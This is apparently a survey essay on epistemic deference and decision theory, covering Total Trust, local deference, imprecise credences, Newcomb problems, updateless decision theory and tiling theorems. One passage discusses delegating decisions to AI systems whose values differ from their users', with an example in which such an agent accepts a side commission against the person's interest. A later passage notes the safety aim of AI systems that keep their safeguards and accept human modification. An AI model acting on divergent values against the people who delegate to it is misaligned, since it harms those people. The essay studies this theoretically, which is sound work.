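$$\pi(\,\cdot\mid P=\rho)=\rho(\,\cdot\mid P=\rho)$$

After learning that Ida is the expert, the newcomer should adopt the opinions Ida would have if she learned it too. Ida would then also be certain that she is the expert, so the conflict disappears. This makes sense because the newcomer has learned something Ida didn't know.

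But New Reflection allows far too much, as *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows. Suppose Ida and Otto are both too humble, and each is 80% confident that the other is the expert. If Ida is the expert, the expert's probability that Ida is the expert is only 0.2, and if Otto is, it is 0.8. So the expert always leans the wrong way, and the newcomer knows it. New Reflection still holds, because either hunter would become certain on being told who the expert is. It constrains only what the newcomer thinks of the opinions the expert *would* have after learning this, not the opinions the expert actually has.

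### Handing over the decision

Dorst and colleagues propose to test deference by decisions. An agent defers to an expert if, for any decision at all, it would at least as soon have the expert's probabilities settle the matter as its own. The utilities remain the agent's. Their slogan is "deferring opinions is deferring decisions", and they call the condition *Value*. Let *S* be the strategy of choosing, in each world, whichever option has the highest expected utility by the expert's probabilities in that world. Value then requires, for every set of options and every option *O* in it, that

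$$\mathbb{E}_\pi(S)\ge\mathbb{E}_\pi(O)$$

where 𝔼 with the subscript *π* is an average using the newcomer's own probabilities.

Suppose somebody offers the newcomer a bet that pays 1 in world *a* and loses 1 in world *b*. If the newcomer asks an innkeeper who knows which hunter is the better judge, the innkeeper will pass the decision on to that hunter.

| | World *a* (Ida is the expert) | World *b* (Otto is the expert) | Newcomer's average |
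|---|---|---|---|
| **Modest expert's probability of *a*** | 0.7 | 0.4 | |
| **Value of the bet to that expert** | 0.4 | −0.2 | |
| **Result of handing over** | accepts, +1 | declines, 0 | +0.5 |
| **Over-humble expert's probability of *a*** | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| **Value of the bet to that expert** | −0.6 | 0.6 | |
| **Result of handing over** | declines, 0 | accepts, −1 | −0.5 |

Deciding alone, the newcomer expects 0 whether they accept or decline the bet. Handing it to the modest expert therefore gains them 0.5 in expectation, and handing it to the over-humble expert loses them 0.5. Since Value covers every possible decision, this one loss is enough to show that the newcomer doesn't value the over-humble expert. Showing that they value the modest expert would take more than this one gain.

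Suppose a ticket pays 1 if Ida is the expert and costs *p*. If *p* is below 0.4, the newcomer would buy it, and so would either hunter. If *p* is above 0.7, nobody would. Between those prices, the modest expert buys only in world *a*, which is exactly when the ticket wins, so handing the decision to the expert is better for the newcomer than either buying or declining. Whatever the price, the newcomer loses nothing by handing over the decision.

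That depends on the newcomer's own opinion, though. A newcomer who is 80% sure that Ida is the expert would expect to gain 0.05 from a ticket costing 0.75. Neither hunter would buy it at that price, so this newcomer would do better to make the decision themselves.

### Total Trust

Value is awkward to check, because there are endlessly many decisions to go through. Dorst and colleagues therefore looked for a condition on the opinions themselves. The result is *Total Trust*: given that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least *t*, one's own estimate is at least *t*. For every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

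$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left(X\mid\mathbb{E}(X)\ge t\right)\ge t$$

where 𝔼 without a subscript is the expert's estimate. The condition also works in reverse, so one's estimate should be low given that the expert's is low.

Total Trust avoids the problem with Reflection because it uses thresholds instead of exact values. Learning that the expert's estimate is at least *t* may tell the newcomer something the expert doesn't know. Total Trust allows this to raise the newcomer's estimate above *t*, but not to lower it below *t*. For example, given that the modest expert's probability of *a* is at least 0.7, the newcomer becomes certain of *a*, which is allowed because 1 is more than 0.7. Given that the over-humble expert's probability is at least 0.8, the newcomer's drops to 0, which isn't allowed.

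Dorst had earlier proposed a principle that applied only to probabilities, including conditional ones, and had conjectured that it was equivalent to Value. Two of his co-authors found a counterexample by computer. It has three possible worlds and a bet that pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third:

| | World 1 (+29) | World 2 (−3) | World 3 (−13) | Value of the bet |
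|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| **Expert in world 1** | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| **Expert in world 2** | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| **Expert in world 3** | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The agent satisfies Dorst's earlier principle, yet it expects to lose on a bet that the expert is certain to accept. Total Trust rules this out because it applies to the bet's payoff as well as to probabilities. The agent knows that the expert's estimate of the payoff is at least 0.3, but its own estimate is −0.26.

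With this change, an agent totally trusts an expert if and only if it values the expert. Half of the proof is short. Suppose Total Trust fails, so that the agent's estimate of *X*, given that the expert's is at least *t*, is below *t*. The agent can either let the expert choose between *X* and a fixed sum, or simply take the sum, which is just below *t* but above the agent's estimate. The expert will choose *X* whenever its own estimate is at least *t*, and in those cases the agent expects more from the fixed sum. So the agent would rather take the sum than let the expert choose. The other half of the proof is longer, and both halves assume a finite number of possible worlds.

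#### Who deserves total trust?

The theory also requires each possible expert's opinions to be an average of what that expert would think after learning that it was the expert and what the other possible experts think. The agent's own opinions must be an average of the possible experts' opinions.

Ida passes the test because her 0.7 is halfway between Otto's 0.4 and the certainty she would have in *a* if she learned that she was the expert. Otto passes because his 0.4 lies between 0 and Ida's 0.7. The newcomer's 0.5 passes because it lies between 0.4 and 0.7, but the more opinionated newcomer's 0.8 doesn't. The over-humble Ida fails because her 0.2 doesn't lie between 1 and Otto's 0.8. Experts may therefore give each other's opinions any weight they like, as long as they don't overshoot those opinions.

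### Expecting the expert to be more accurate

Most people would say they let an expert decide because the expert is more likely to be right. Dorst and colleagues prove a version of this claim. An agent totally trusts an expert about a quantity if and only if it expects the expert's estimate to be more accurate than its own by every reasonable measure of accuracy (or equally accurate, if it is sure the two estimates are the same). A measure is reasonable if anyone who uses it expects their own estimate to score better than any other particular number.

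The word "every" matters because an expert can be more accurate than the agent on average and still make a particular decision worse, as a simplified version of one of their examples shows. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance of a storm. The expert knows when a storm is coming, but when none is coming the expert still gives it a 40% chance. Measured by average squared error, where lower is better, the agent scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 and the expert scores 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128. Now suppose that staying at home means a loss of 3 and being caught in a storm means a loss of 10. The agent would go out, with an expected loss of 2. The expert would always keep the agent at home, with a loss of 3.

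A different measure could give most of its weight to whether an estimate is on the right side of 30%, the threshold for this decision. By that measure, the agent expects to be more accurate than the expert. Some philosophers think that squared error is the only legitimate measure, and if they are right, the link between accuracy and deference does not hold. But different decisions have different thresholds, which is a good reason to allow different measures.

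Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a more direct proof for an expert's opinions as a whole. It uses Jason Konek's measure, which scores opinions by the bets they lead people to take. The error is the amount lost by accepting a losing bet or the gain missed by turning down a winning one, and the measure's weights set how much each bet matters. An agent totally trusts an expert exactly when it expects the expert to do at least as well as itself under all suitable weights. Because this measure defines accuracy in terms of making good decisions, the equivalence between accuracy and Value is less surprising.

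### Trusting a forecaster about the weather only

Few experts deserve trust about everything. An agent has reason to defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Dorst and colleagues call deference *local* when it is limited to a particular question. The agent trusts the expert only about quantities that depend on the answer to that question, and is willing to hand over only the decisions whose outcomes depend on nothing else.

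If an expert is certain of being the expert and the agent defers on everything, Total Trust and Reflection come to the same thing. Local deference separates them even when the expert has no self-doubt. Suppose the newcomer has these opinions about a forecaster, adapted from an example of theirs:

| Forecast of rain | Probability that she gives it | Newcomer's probability of rain, given the forecast |
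|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 1/4 | 100% |
| **60%** | 1/2 | 50% |
| **0%** | 1/4 | 0% |

The newcomer doesn't reflect her, because after hearing her forecast of 60%, the newcomer's probability of rain is 50%. But given that her forecast is at least 60%, the newcomer's probability is (1/4 + 1/4) ÷ 3/4, or about 67%. Given that her forecast is at most 60%, it is about 33%. So the newcomer totally trusts her about rain.

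Exploiting the disagreement would require a bet on rain that is called off unless the forecast is 60%. In the newcomer's view, the forecaster would pay too much for that bet. But the bet's outcome depends on both the forecast and whether it rains, so accepting it isn't a decision about rain alone, and local deference doesn't cover it.

#### Listening and then deciding

The newcomer can do even better by combining the forecast with their own opinion. Suppose a ticket costs 55 and pays 100 if it rains.

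- If the newcomer decides without the forecaster, rain is 50% likely, the ticket isn't worth its price, and the newcomer gets 0.
- If the forecaster decides, she buys when her forecast is 100% or 60%. The newcomer expects 1/4 × 45 + 1/2 × (−5) = 8.75.
- If the newcomer hears the forecast and then decides, the newcomer buys only when the forecast is 100%, and expects 1/4 × 45 = 11.25.

Someone who reflected the forecaster would gain nothing from deciding for themselves after hearing the forecast, since their opinion would then match hers, but a newcomer who trusts her without reflecting her still has something to add. Even the over-humble hunters would be useful to a newcomer who heard their opinion first and could do the opposite. Handing a decision over is therefore a fallback for an agent that can't consult the expert and then think for itself.

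The theory of local deference is less complete than the theory of global deference. The equivalence with expected accuracy holds for a single quantity. An agent that would hand over every decision about a question to an expert also totally trusts the expert about that question, but the converse is still a conjecture.

### Experts without exact probabilities

So far every expert has had an exact probability for everything. An expert might instead think that the chance of rain is somewhere between 50% and 80%, without favouring any number in that range. Philosophers often represent such *imprecise* opinions by a set of probability functions, and say that the expert judges something only if every function in the set agrees on it.

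It is harder to say what it would mean to copy an opinion that is a set of probabilities. Molinari (2024), in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, discusses a puzzle from Roger White. Jack knows whether some claim is true. The newcomer doesn't, and has the set of probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 for it. Jack paints over both sides of a fair coin and writes "true" on one and "false" on the other, with the correct word on the heads side. He then tosses it. A friend who shares all of the newcomer's opinions sees the coin land with "true" facing up. The coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so the friend's probabilities for heads are now 0.4 and 0.6. If "false" had landed facing up, they would have been 0.6 and 0.4.

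The newcomer therefore knows in advance that the friend, who has seen more, will assign heads the set of probabilities {0.4, 0.6}. The newcomer's own probability that a fair coin landed heads is 0.5. If deferring meant copying the friend's set for each claim, the newcomer would have to give up a reasonable probability of 0.5 without learning anything.

Molinari considers two principles that avoid this:

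- *Identity Reflection* tells the agent to adopt the expert's whole set of probability functions on learning what it is. The newcomer can satisfy it, because the friend's whole set depends on which word landed facing up, even though the range for heads doesn't.
- *Pointwise Reflection* looks at one quantity at a time. If the expert's estimates of it form a certain set, the agent's estimates should fall inside that set. The newcomer's 0.5 is not in {0.4, 0.6}, but it would be if the expert's set also included everything in between.

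He shows that when the sets have no such gaps, the pointwise principle follows from Identity Reflection but is weaker. He argues for both principles much as Dorst and colleagues argue for theirs, starting from the idea that one defers to opinions that one expects to lead to better decisions. His principles extend Reflection rather than Total Trust, so they assume that the expert is certain of its own opinions. Ida and Otto would need a theory that covers both modesty and imprecision.

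### Experts who want something else

So far, the expert has also chosen by the agent's utilities, but another player often would not. In the example game, Row would be foolish to let Column choose Row's move. Column gets 3 more if Row cooperates, whatever Column does, so Column would have Row cooperate, against Row's interest, even if the two had the same beliefs. Deferring is less risky for Row in the stag hunt. A Column who is hunting the stag wants Row to hunt it too. A Column who is hunting a hare gets 3 whatever Row does, so Row would have to rely on Column's goodwill.

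*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, December 2025) extends the theory to experts with different values. The paper is about when people should delegate decisions to AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent with beliefs and utilities. The paper separates three things that matter to the person delegating: how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its *reach* (which decisions and options are open to it).

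An agent can trust an expert's beliefs and still do worse by letting the expert decide, if the two have different values. Suppose the newcomer's bet on Ida now loses 1.2 in world *b* instead of 1. The modest expert values the bet at 0.34 in world *a* and −0.32 in world *b*, so letting the expert decide still earns the newcomer 0.5 on average. Now suppose a bookmaker offers the expert a commission of 0.5 for accepting. In world *b* this raises the bet's value to Otto, the expert there, to 0.18. The expert therefore accepts in both worlds, and the newcomer averages −0.1. The newcomer trusts the hunters' beliefs as much as before, but should now turn the bet down without asking them.

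Herrmann and colleagues prove what it would take to hand over *every* decision to such an agent. Whenever learning the agent's beliefs and utilities would make you strictly prefer one act to another, the agent must strictly prefer it too. The theorem requires a rich set of possible acts and an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, so it doesn't cover modest experts such as Ida and Otto. It also assumes that an indifferent agent might choose either way, which is the worry about a Column who is going after a hare. Hardly any two agents agree this closely, so the result is a strong argument against handing over every decision.

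#### Trading accuracy against values

Handing over a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get 0. On her own she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob sees one of the numbers that isn't in the box, which leaves two possibilities. If he shared Alice's values, he would leave the box shut after seeing the 8 and open it otherwise, and Alice would average 2.33 by letting him decide.

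But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to Bob than to Alice, with equal probability. When it is worth 4 more, he opens the box whatever he sees, and Alice averages 2, the same as if she decided herself. When it is worth 3 less, he opens it only if he has seen the −5, and she averages 1.83. Delegating therefore gives her an average of 1.92, so she should keep the decision. Bob's better information raises her average by 0.33, but his different values lower it by 0.42. If their values differed a little less, she should delegate.

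Reach, meaning the options an agent has access to, can outweigh both. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob can find boxes that Alice can't. Her three boxes are worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average if opened. She leaves the last one shut, and averages 0.67 a box. Bob faces the same three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5, and averages 1.9. He could keep up to 1.23 a box for himself and Alice would still gain by letting him choose. In an extreme case, you would do better to delegate even to an agent that was trying to harm you, if the worst option it could reach was better than your best. Greater reach can also be dangerous, because the agent may have access to options much worse than any of yours.

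Herrmann and colleagues compare cases like these with a score that also penalises an agent for the gains it misses. This penalty makes little difference when both parties face the same problems. When they don't, it can lower an agent's score for opportunities it meets but doesn't take, even if that agent earns more. An expected utility maximiser would instead compare average payoffs, as above, which gives the same verdicts in these two examples.

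### Deference by expected utility

In all of this work on decisions, deferring is a way of maximising expected utility. The newcomer lets the expert decide because, by the newcomer's own probabilities and utilities, no other option has a higher expected utility. Dorst and colleagues use "deference" for the relation that should hold between a person's opinions and an expert's, and say they aren't analysing an everyday notion.

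Deferring to someone's judgement in the everyday sense can differ from valuing their opinions, which here means preferring that they decide. A soldier who follows an order while expecting it to turn out badly defers to the officer's judgement in the everyday sense, but doesn't value the officer's opinions. A walker who would gladly let a forecaster decide, but never gets the chance, values the forecaster's opinions without following them.

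The theory also requires the person deferring to have many probabilities already. To tell that the modest hunters were worth following and the over-humble ones weren't, the newcomer needed probabilities for who knows the valley better and for what each hunter thinks about it. A real newcomer might not have these. They could ask the innkeeper which hunter to trust, but under the same theory they would then need an opinion about the innkeeper.

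## Does an agent defer to its earlier self or to its later self?

A newcomer who can't tell which hunter to trust could also wait. In a year the newcomer will know the valley better and will probably still want the same things. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises subjective expected utility (SEU) never expects to lose by getting free information before choosing. Such an agent is content to leave a decision to its better-informed later self.

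Suppose the cook can hold the sixth egg up to a lamp that shows whether it is good. Without the lamp, the best option is the second dish, which has an SEU of 3.8. With the lamp, the cook breaks a good egg into the bowl (utility 5) and a rotten one into the second dish (utility 3), so the SEU is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6.

The proof is short. Let *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on be the things the agent might learn, exactly one of which is true, and let *EU*(*a* | *Eᵢ*) be the expected utility of act *a* once the agent has learned *Eᵢ*. Then

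$$\max_a\sum_i P(E_i)\,EU(a\mid E_i)\ \le\ \sum_i P(E_i)\,\max_a EU(a\mid E_i)$$

An agent that picks the best act for each case does at least as well as one that must pick a single act for every case, because it could still pick the same act every time.

The later self must want what the earlier self wants, but people's preferences often change predictably. Suppose somebody divides the value of any sum by one plus the number of weeks they must wait for it. In week zero, they prefer $150 in week eleven (valued at 12.5) to $100 in week ten (9.1). When week ten arrives, they prefer the $100 (100 against 75). Judged by its own preferences, the earlier self would do better to prevent the later self from choosing the $100.

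Good's proof also uses the same probabilities *P*(*Eᵢ*) on both sides, so it assumes that what the agent would find doesn't depend on whether it looks. That is true of an egg, but it can be false when someone else predicts the agent. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may look into the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about the agent's final choice. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and doesn't look will take one box and expects $990,000. If it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. Before looking, it would therefore expect the opaque box to be empty and value the game at $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking.

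An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) takes both boxes whether or not it looks first, so looking doesn't reduce its payoff. But it too would rather not leave the choice to its later self, since it would commit to taking one box if it could do that before the prediction. Schwarz describes such a commitment as turning the later self into an automaton that carries out the earlier self's plan.

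### The well-informed friend

In one argument for CDT, a friend can see into the opaque box and would recommend taking both boxes, whatever she saw. The agent already knows what she would say, so it can follow her advice without hearing it. George Schlesinger gave an early version of this argument in the 1970s. The argument relies on the agent deferring to a better-informed judge who shares its aims, and a later self who had seen the money could replace the friend.

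In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz finds the argument persuasive and states the principle behind it. If you would prefer *A* to *B* given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer *A* to *B* before you know the answer. People who violate this principle can have plans they can't carry out. Suppose a one-boxer registers a choice, learns what is in the opaque box, and may then switch for $10. The one-boxer's favourite plan is to take one box and not switch. But once they know what the box contains, they will pay $10 to get another $1,000.

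The principle doesn't support everything a friend might say. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe three boxes. The middle one contains $9. One of the other two contains $10 and the last is empty, but the agent doesn't know which of them has the money. A friend who could see inside would never recommend the middle box, yet the agent should take it, because $9 beats an even chance of $10. The agent knows that one of the other boxes is better, but can't use that knowledge without knowing which one.

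Another of their cases counts more strongly against the friend's advice. An agent can press a white or a black button, each of which pays out the contents of a different box. A predictor has put $100 in the box whose button she expects the agent *not* to press, and nothing in the other. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor correctly predicts 90% of right-handed presses and only 50% of left-handed ones. Whatever the boxes contain, the friend would say that pressing either button with the right hand is better by $5 than pressing it with the left. But agents who use their right hand average 0.1 × 100 + 5 = $15, while those who use their left average 0.5 × 100 = $50.

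Spencer and Wells would use the left hand here and still take both of Newcomb's boxes. They think an agent should do what is actually best only if it can know which option that is, and would still know after deciding on it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 before and after the decision. The button problem doesn't, because an agent who decides to press white with the right hand gains a reason to think the money is behind black. They also point out that everyone who faces the buttons chooses in a room with exactly $105 in it, so differences in earnings reflect differences in choice, whereas one-boxers in Newcomb's problem mostly choose in rooms with more money.

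#### The one-boxer's reply

Philosophers who lean towards EDT, among whom Huttegger counts Arif Ahmed, Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, need to answer the argument about the friend. Schwarz reports Ahmed's answer, a case where a better-informed adviser seems to give bad advice. A soldier can spend their money on armour or on drink before a battle. If survival is worth 100 and drink 1, and the soldier has a 90% chance of surviving with armour and 50% without, buying armour has an expected value of 90 and buying drink 51.

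A time traveller offers to tell the soldier whether they will survive. Armour is a waste of money if the answer is no, and unnecessary if it is yes. So the soldier would prefer to buy drink given either answer, but should clearly buy armour without knowing the answer. If that is right, knowing what an informed adviser would recommend isn't always a reason to follow the recommendation.

Schwarz disputes what the soldier should do after the news. Suppose the time traveller says that the soldier will die, and the soldier chooses drink. If everyone who dies in armour would also have died without it, then armour would have prevented 40 of every 50 unarmoured deaths. The soldier should therefore think that armour would probably have saved them, and can hardly be content with the decision. Schwarz expects people's intuitions about the soldier to divide in the same way as their intuitions about Newcomb's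 problem. If they do, the example will not change either side's view.

The two advisers also differ in that the friend reports something the agent's choice can't influence, while armour greatly affects whether the soldier survives. A two-boxer could accept the principle only for facts that the agent's choice can't influence, and then the soldier's case would not be a counterexample. A one-boxer will object that this restriction assumes that only causal influence matters, which is the point in dispute.

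#### Foreseeable regret

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, turns the same idea into a requirement on decision theories. He suggests that a rational person should not be able to foresee that they will regret their decisions, a principle he calls Desire Reflection. He argues that EDT violates it and CDT doesn't. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer can foresee wanting both boxes after learning what is in the opaque one. He adds in a note that the principle allows foreseeable changes of taste, such as expecting to like olives at forty. It applies to agents whose desires stay the same but who can predict that new information will make them regret their choice. Arntzenius finds CDT unsatisfactory too and proposes a new theory.

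Schwarz replies that Desire Reflection is false if it is about how good the news of an act would be. The earnings in Newcomb's problem follow Simpson's paradox, in which an act is worse news given each answer to a question but better news overall. Schwarz thinks this only shows that being good news differs from being the right choice.

The friend and the principle against regret both favour the later, better-informed point of view, but someone who expects to be predicted may have good reason to favour the earlier one.

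### Deferring to the prior

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov described a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, who predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives the agent $100 if so. The agent knows all this.

| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
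| **Agent who would pay** | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| **Agent who would refuse** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that has updated on the coin landing heads sees only a choice between losing $10 and losing nothing, so both CDT and EDT recommend refusing to pay. Before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to be one that pays. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the agent facing Omega has no chance of a reward, because it knows that the prize depended on the coin landing tails.

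Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends paying. Wei Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses an action for the observation *o* by this rule, in the notation of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*:

$$\pi^*(o)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_p\left(u\mid \pi^*(o)=a\right)$$

Here *π*\* is the agent's policy, *u* is utility, and the average uses the agent's prior *p*, the probabilities it had before observing anything. An evidential decision theorist would also condition on having observed *o*. UDT does not, and evaluates *a* only by the average utility, under the prior, if the agent responds to *o* with *a*.

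We can describe this as deference to an earlier self. An agent who pays Omega accepts that the coin landed heads but acts on probabilities it no longer holds. Dorst and colleagues treated deferring in opinion and deferring in decision as the same thing, but a UDT agent separates them by basing its opinions on the latest evidence and its decisions on the prior. The earlier self may also be fictional, because the agent need never have thought about Omega before the coin landed. Demski and colleagues instead describe the agent as maximising welfare across its possible selves, so the self who sees heads gives up $10 to benefit the self who sees tails.

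#### Transparent Newcomb

In another problem, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the large box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. The agent sees it is full. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. UDT recommends leaving the $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, average earnings are about the same as in the original problem, so here too, agents who would leave the $1,000 end up much richer.

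In a stranger version, the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box even on seeing the large one empty. UDT recommends leaving the small box and its $1,000 even then. If the predictor never errs, an agent with this policy always finds the large box full, so it never has to carry the policy out.

#### Red and green buttons

Dai himself noticed a flaw in UDT 1.0. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with an agent who chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, hears that this is the second round, and chooses again. It gets $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.0 considers only one round at a time. If the prior gives probability *q* to pressing red in the other round, green is worth 10(1 − *q*) and red is worth 5*q*, so the agent presses red whenever *q*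 is above 2/3. It may press red in both rounds and get $5 instead of $10. The agent faces the same difficulty across the two rounds as the two stag hunters do, although it is a single agent with one set of wants.

Dai's UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^*=\underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_p\left(u\mid \pi^*=\pi\right)$$

Pressing green in both rounds is the best policy, so the agent presses green. (UDT 1.0 would manage this too if the agent couldn't tell the rounds apart, because a single choice would then cover both.)

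### When does an agent trust its later self?

If an agent acts as its earlier self would have wanted, the earlier self should have no reason to interfere. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this. They say that one agent *trusts* another if, given the opportunity, it doesn't prefer to modify the other. The two may be the same agent at different times. A property *tiles* if an agent that has it doesn't want to remove it from its later selves.

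Whether an agent trusts another depends on how it could modify the other. If it could force any particular act, trust is close to being willing to hand over the decision, since the trusting agent sees nothing to gain by overruling the other. Causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't tile, meaning that an agent who follows it wouldn't always leave its later self free to follow it, because before the prediction in Newcomb's problem the agent would bind its later self to take only one box.

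Philosophers have an older and weaker standard called dynamic consistency, which requires agents to carry out the plans they make. A *sophisticated* chooser meets it by predicting its own later choices and planning only what it will actually do. A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that such an agent can refuse to pay Omega and still be consistent, because it never planned to pay. Another commenter replies that the agent would still change its decision theory if it could do so before hearing how the coin landed.

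Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff began the study of tiling in 2013 with agents who act only on what they can prove. To approve a successor that uses the same axioms, such an agent would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, which lets two FairBots cooperate, implies that the agent can't do this in general. Stuart Armstrong observed that the theorem doesn't hold for agents who reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues build on his observation.

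#### The theorems

Some fairness assumption is unavoidable, since an environment could punish agents for staying as they are. The *Policy Fairness* assumption requires two policies with the same outward behaviour to have the same expected utility. Under it, an environment may punish agents for walking east, but not for the kind of chip they run on.

The theorem about UDT 1.1 assumes only Policy Fairness. For any policy that involves self-modification, such as a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron, there is another policy in which the robot only pretends to use the iron and then behaves as the rewired robot would have. The two policies are equally good by Policy Fairness, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification.

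Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying. A single calculation has chosen every action in advance, so the agent at one moment isn't really trusting itself at another. Powerful agents can't work like this, because they have to do new thinking in new situations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean Principle* therefore requires tiling results to allow for an agent that trusts another without being able to predict what it will do.

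UDT 1.0 suits the principle better, since it considers one observation at a time. But an agent with the red and green buttons might well want to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues add an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers it separately. The button case violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is the best policy but each press of green can look worse than red. Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

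The proof is only a few lines long because it relies heavily on one assumption. The agent trusts itself because it assumes that its choices are never trapped in a bad pattern, an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They would like the agent to infer that it can trust itself from what it knows about how it decides.

They come closer with a further theorem about UDT 1.0, which replaces these assumptions with five others:

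- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force another self-modification.
- A self-modification is worth the same as pretending to modify oneself and then taking the forced action anyway.
- The agent expects that if its later self chooses the action belonging to the best pair of actions, the result will be at least as good as that best pair, even though the agent doesn't know which action it will be.
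- The later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- The agent is certain that its later actions come from the UDT 1.0 rule.

This agent knows how it will decide later but not what it will do, and it concludes that there is nothing to fix. But the third assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. The limits on self-modification are also severe, and the proof needs probabilities about the agent's own expectations, which are hard to define without contradiction.

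The researchers pursue these theorems partly for AI safety. People would like an AI system not to want to remove its own safeguards, and to be content to let people change it. The researchers say the theorems are still far from yielding practical advice on either goal.

### Is the designer answering a different question?

Perhaps UDT and its rivals don't disagree. Cole Wyeth treats *action theory*, *policy theory* and *agent theory* as different fields. The first is about finding the best action, the second about finding the best policy when the environment may read it, and the third about how best to build an agent physically. Daniel Herrmann similarly holds that UDT applies EDT's test to policies instead of actions. It can be true both that an agent facing Omega after heads does best to refuse and that paying is the best policy.

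Abram Demski thinks this reconciliation is too easy. He says an adviser starts from a *decision-point*, which consists of an agent's beliefs, wants and available actions at a given moment. A designer starts from a *decision problem*, a function that takes a whole way of deciding and returns the outcome of using it. The function may run the agent's way of deciding several times, as Omega does when it imagines the other result of the toss, but it can't read the agent's source code.

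A decision problem can have a fault that can't be seen at the decision-point. In the smoking lesion, 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. If everyone in that world follows CDT, then everyone smokes, so there are no non-smokers and smoking is no evidence of the lesion. An agent who knows that it follows CDT can't both believe the statistics and think that they apply to agents like itself. Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for an agent when the beliefs it gives the agent match what happens once the agent is in it. He thinks it is unfair to blame a theory for a bad choice in a problem that gives the theory's followers false beliefs.

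Transparent Newcomb is calibrated in the sense that, whatever decision procedure an agent uses, the predictor can work out what it would do on seeing a full box and fill the box accordingly. By a stricter standard, the problem is faulty, because the agent the predictor imagines "sees" a full box that may not exist. The problem meets the stricter standard only if the agent knows it may be imaginary. The agent then has an ordinary reason to leave the $1,000, since its choice might determine whether the real box is full. Demski prefers the looser standard because it covers more problems, and by that standard UDT does best on average, though he allows that both standards capture something.

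Lewis rejected requirements like these because agents who are wrong about themselves need advice too, which is much the same reason he rejected the tickle defence. A designer has less reason to plan for such agents, since nobody deliberately builds them that way.

Calibration helps a theory most when its followers never reach the situation where its advice looks bad. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who would walk away from both boxes never sees an empty one. But in counterfactual mugging, the coin lands heads half the time whether or not the agent would pay, and an agent who pays really does lose $10. Demski's argument therefore also needs the claim that we should judge a way of deciding by its average result, which Wyeth and Herrmann say belongs to a separate question.

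Demski also has an argument that doesn't depend on averages. He views a natural agent as a collection of parts and moments that serve shared purposes, and good advice to such a collection shouldn't set its members against one another. That counts against an agent whose earlier self would pay to restrain its later self. But Demski also allows an agent to care only about the real world, and to learn what it cares about partly by seeing how the coin landed. Such an agent may refuse to pay Omega without any conflict between its earlier and later selves. So on his view, whether to pay depends on what those selves both care about.

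### Which prior?

CDT and EDT can work from the agent's current beliefs alone. A UDT agent must also know which of its past or imagined states of belief to defer to as its prior, and a decision problem doesn't specify this. A mistake in that prior can affect the agent's decisions permanently.

A policy chosen in advance can still respond to ordinary evidence, but whether it should depends on how Omega awards the prize. Demski and colleagues change counterfactual mugging so that the coin may be biased, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses. Suppose that after tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done if it had seen the same practice tosses followed by heads. The agent should then pay if the probability of heads, given those tosses, is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses, that probability is 11/12, so the best policy is to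 refuse. Suppose instead that Omega awards the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. Paying after any particular set of practice tosses raises the expected prize by $50 times the probability of seeing that set, and costs at most $10 times that probability, so the agent should pay whatever it has seen.

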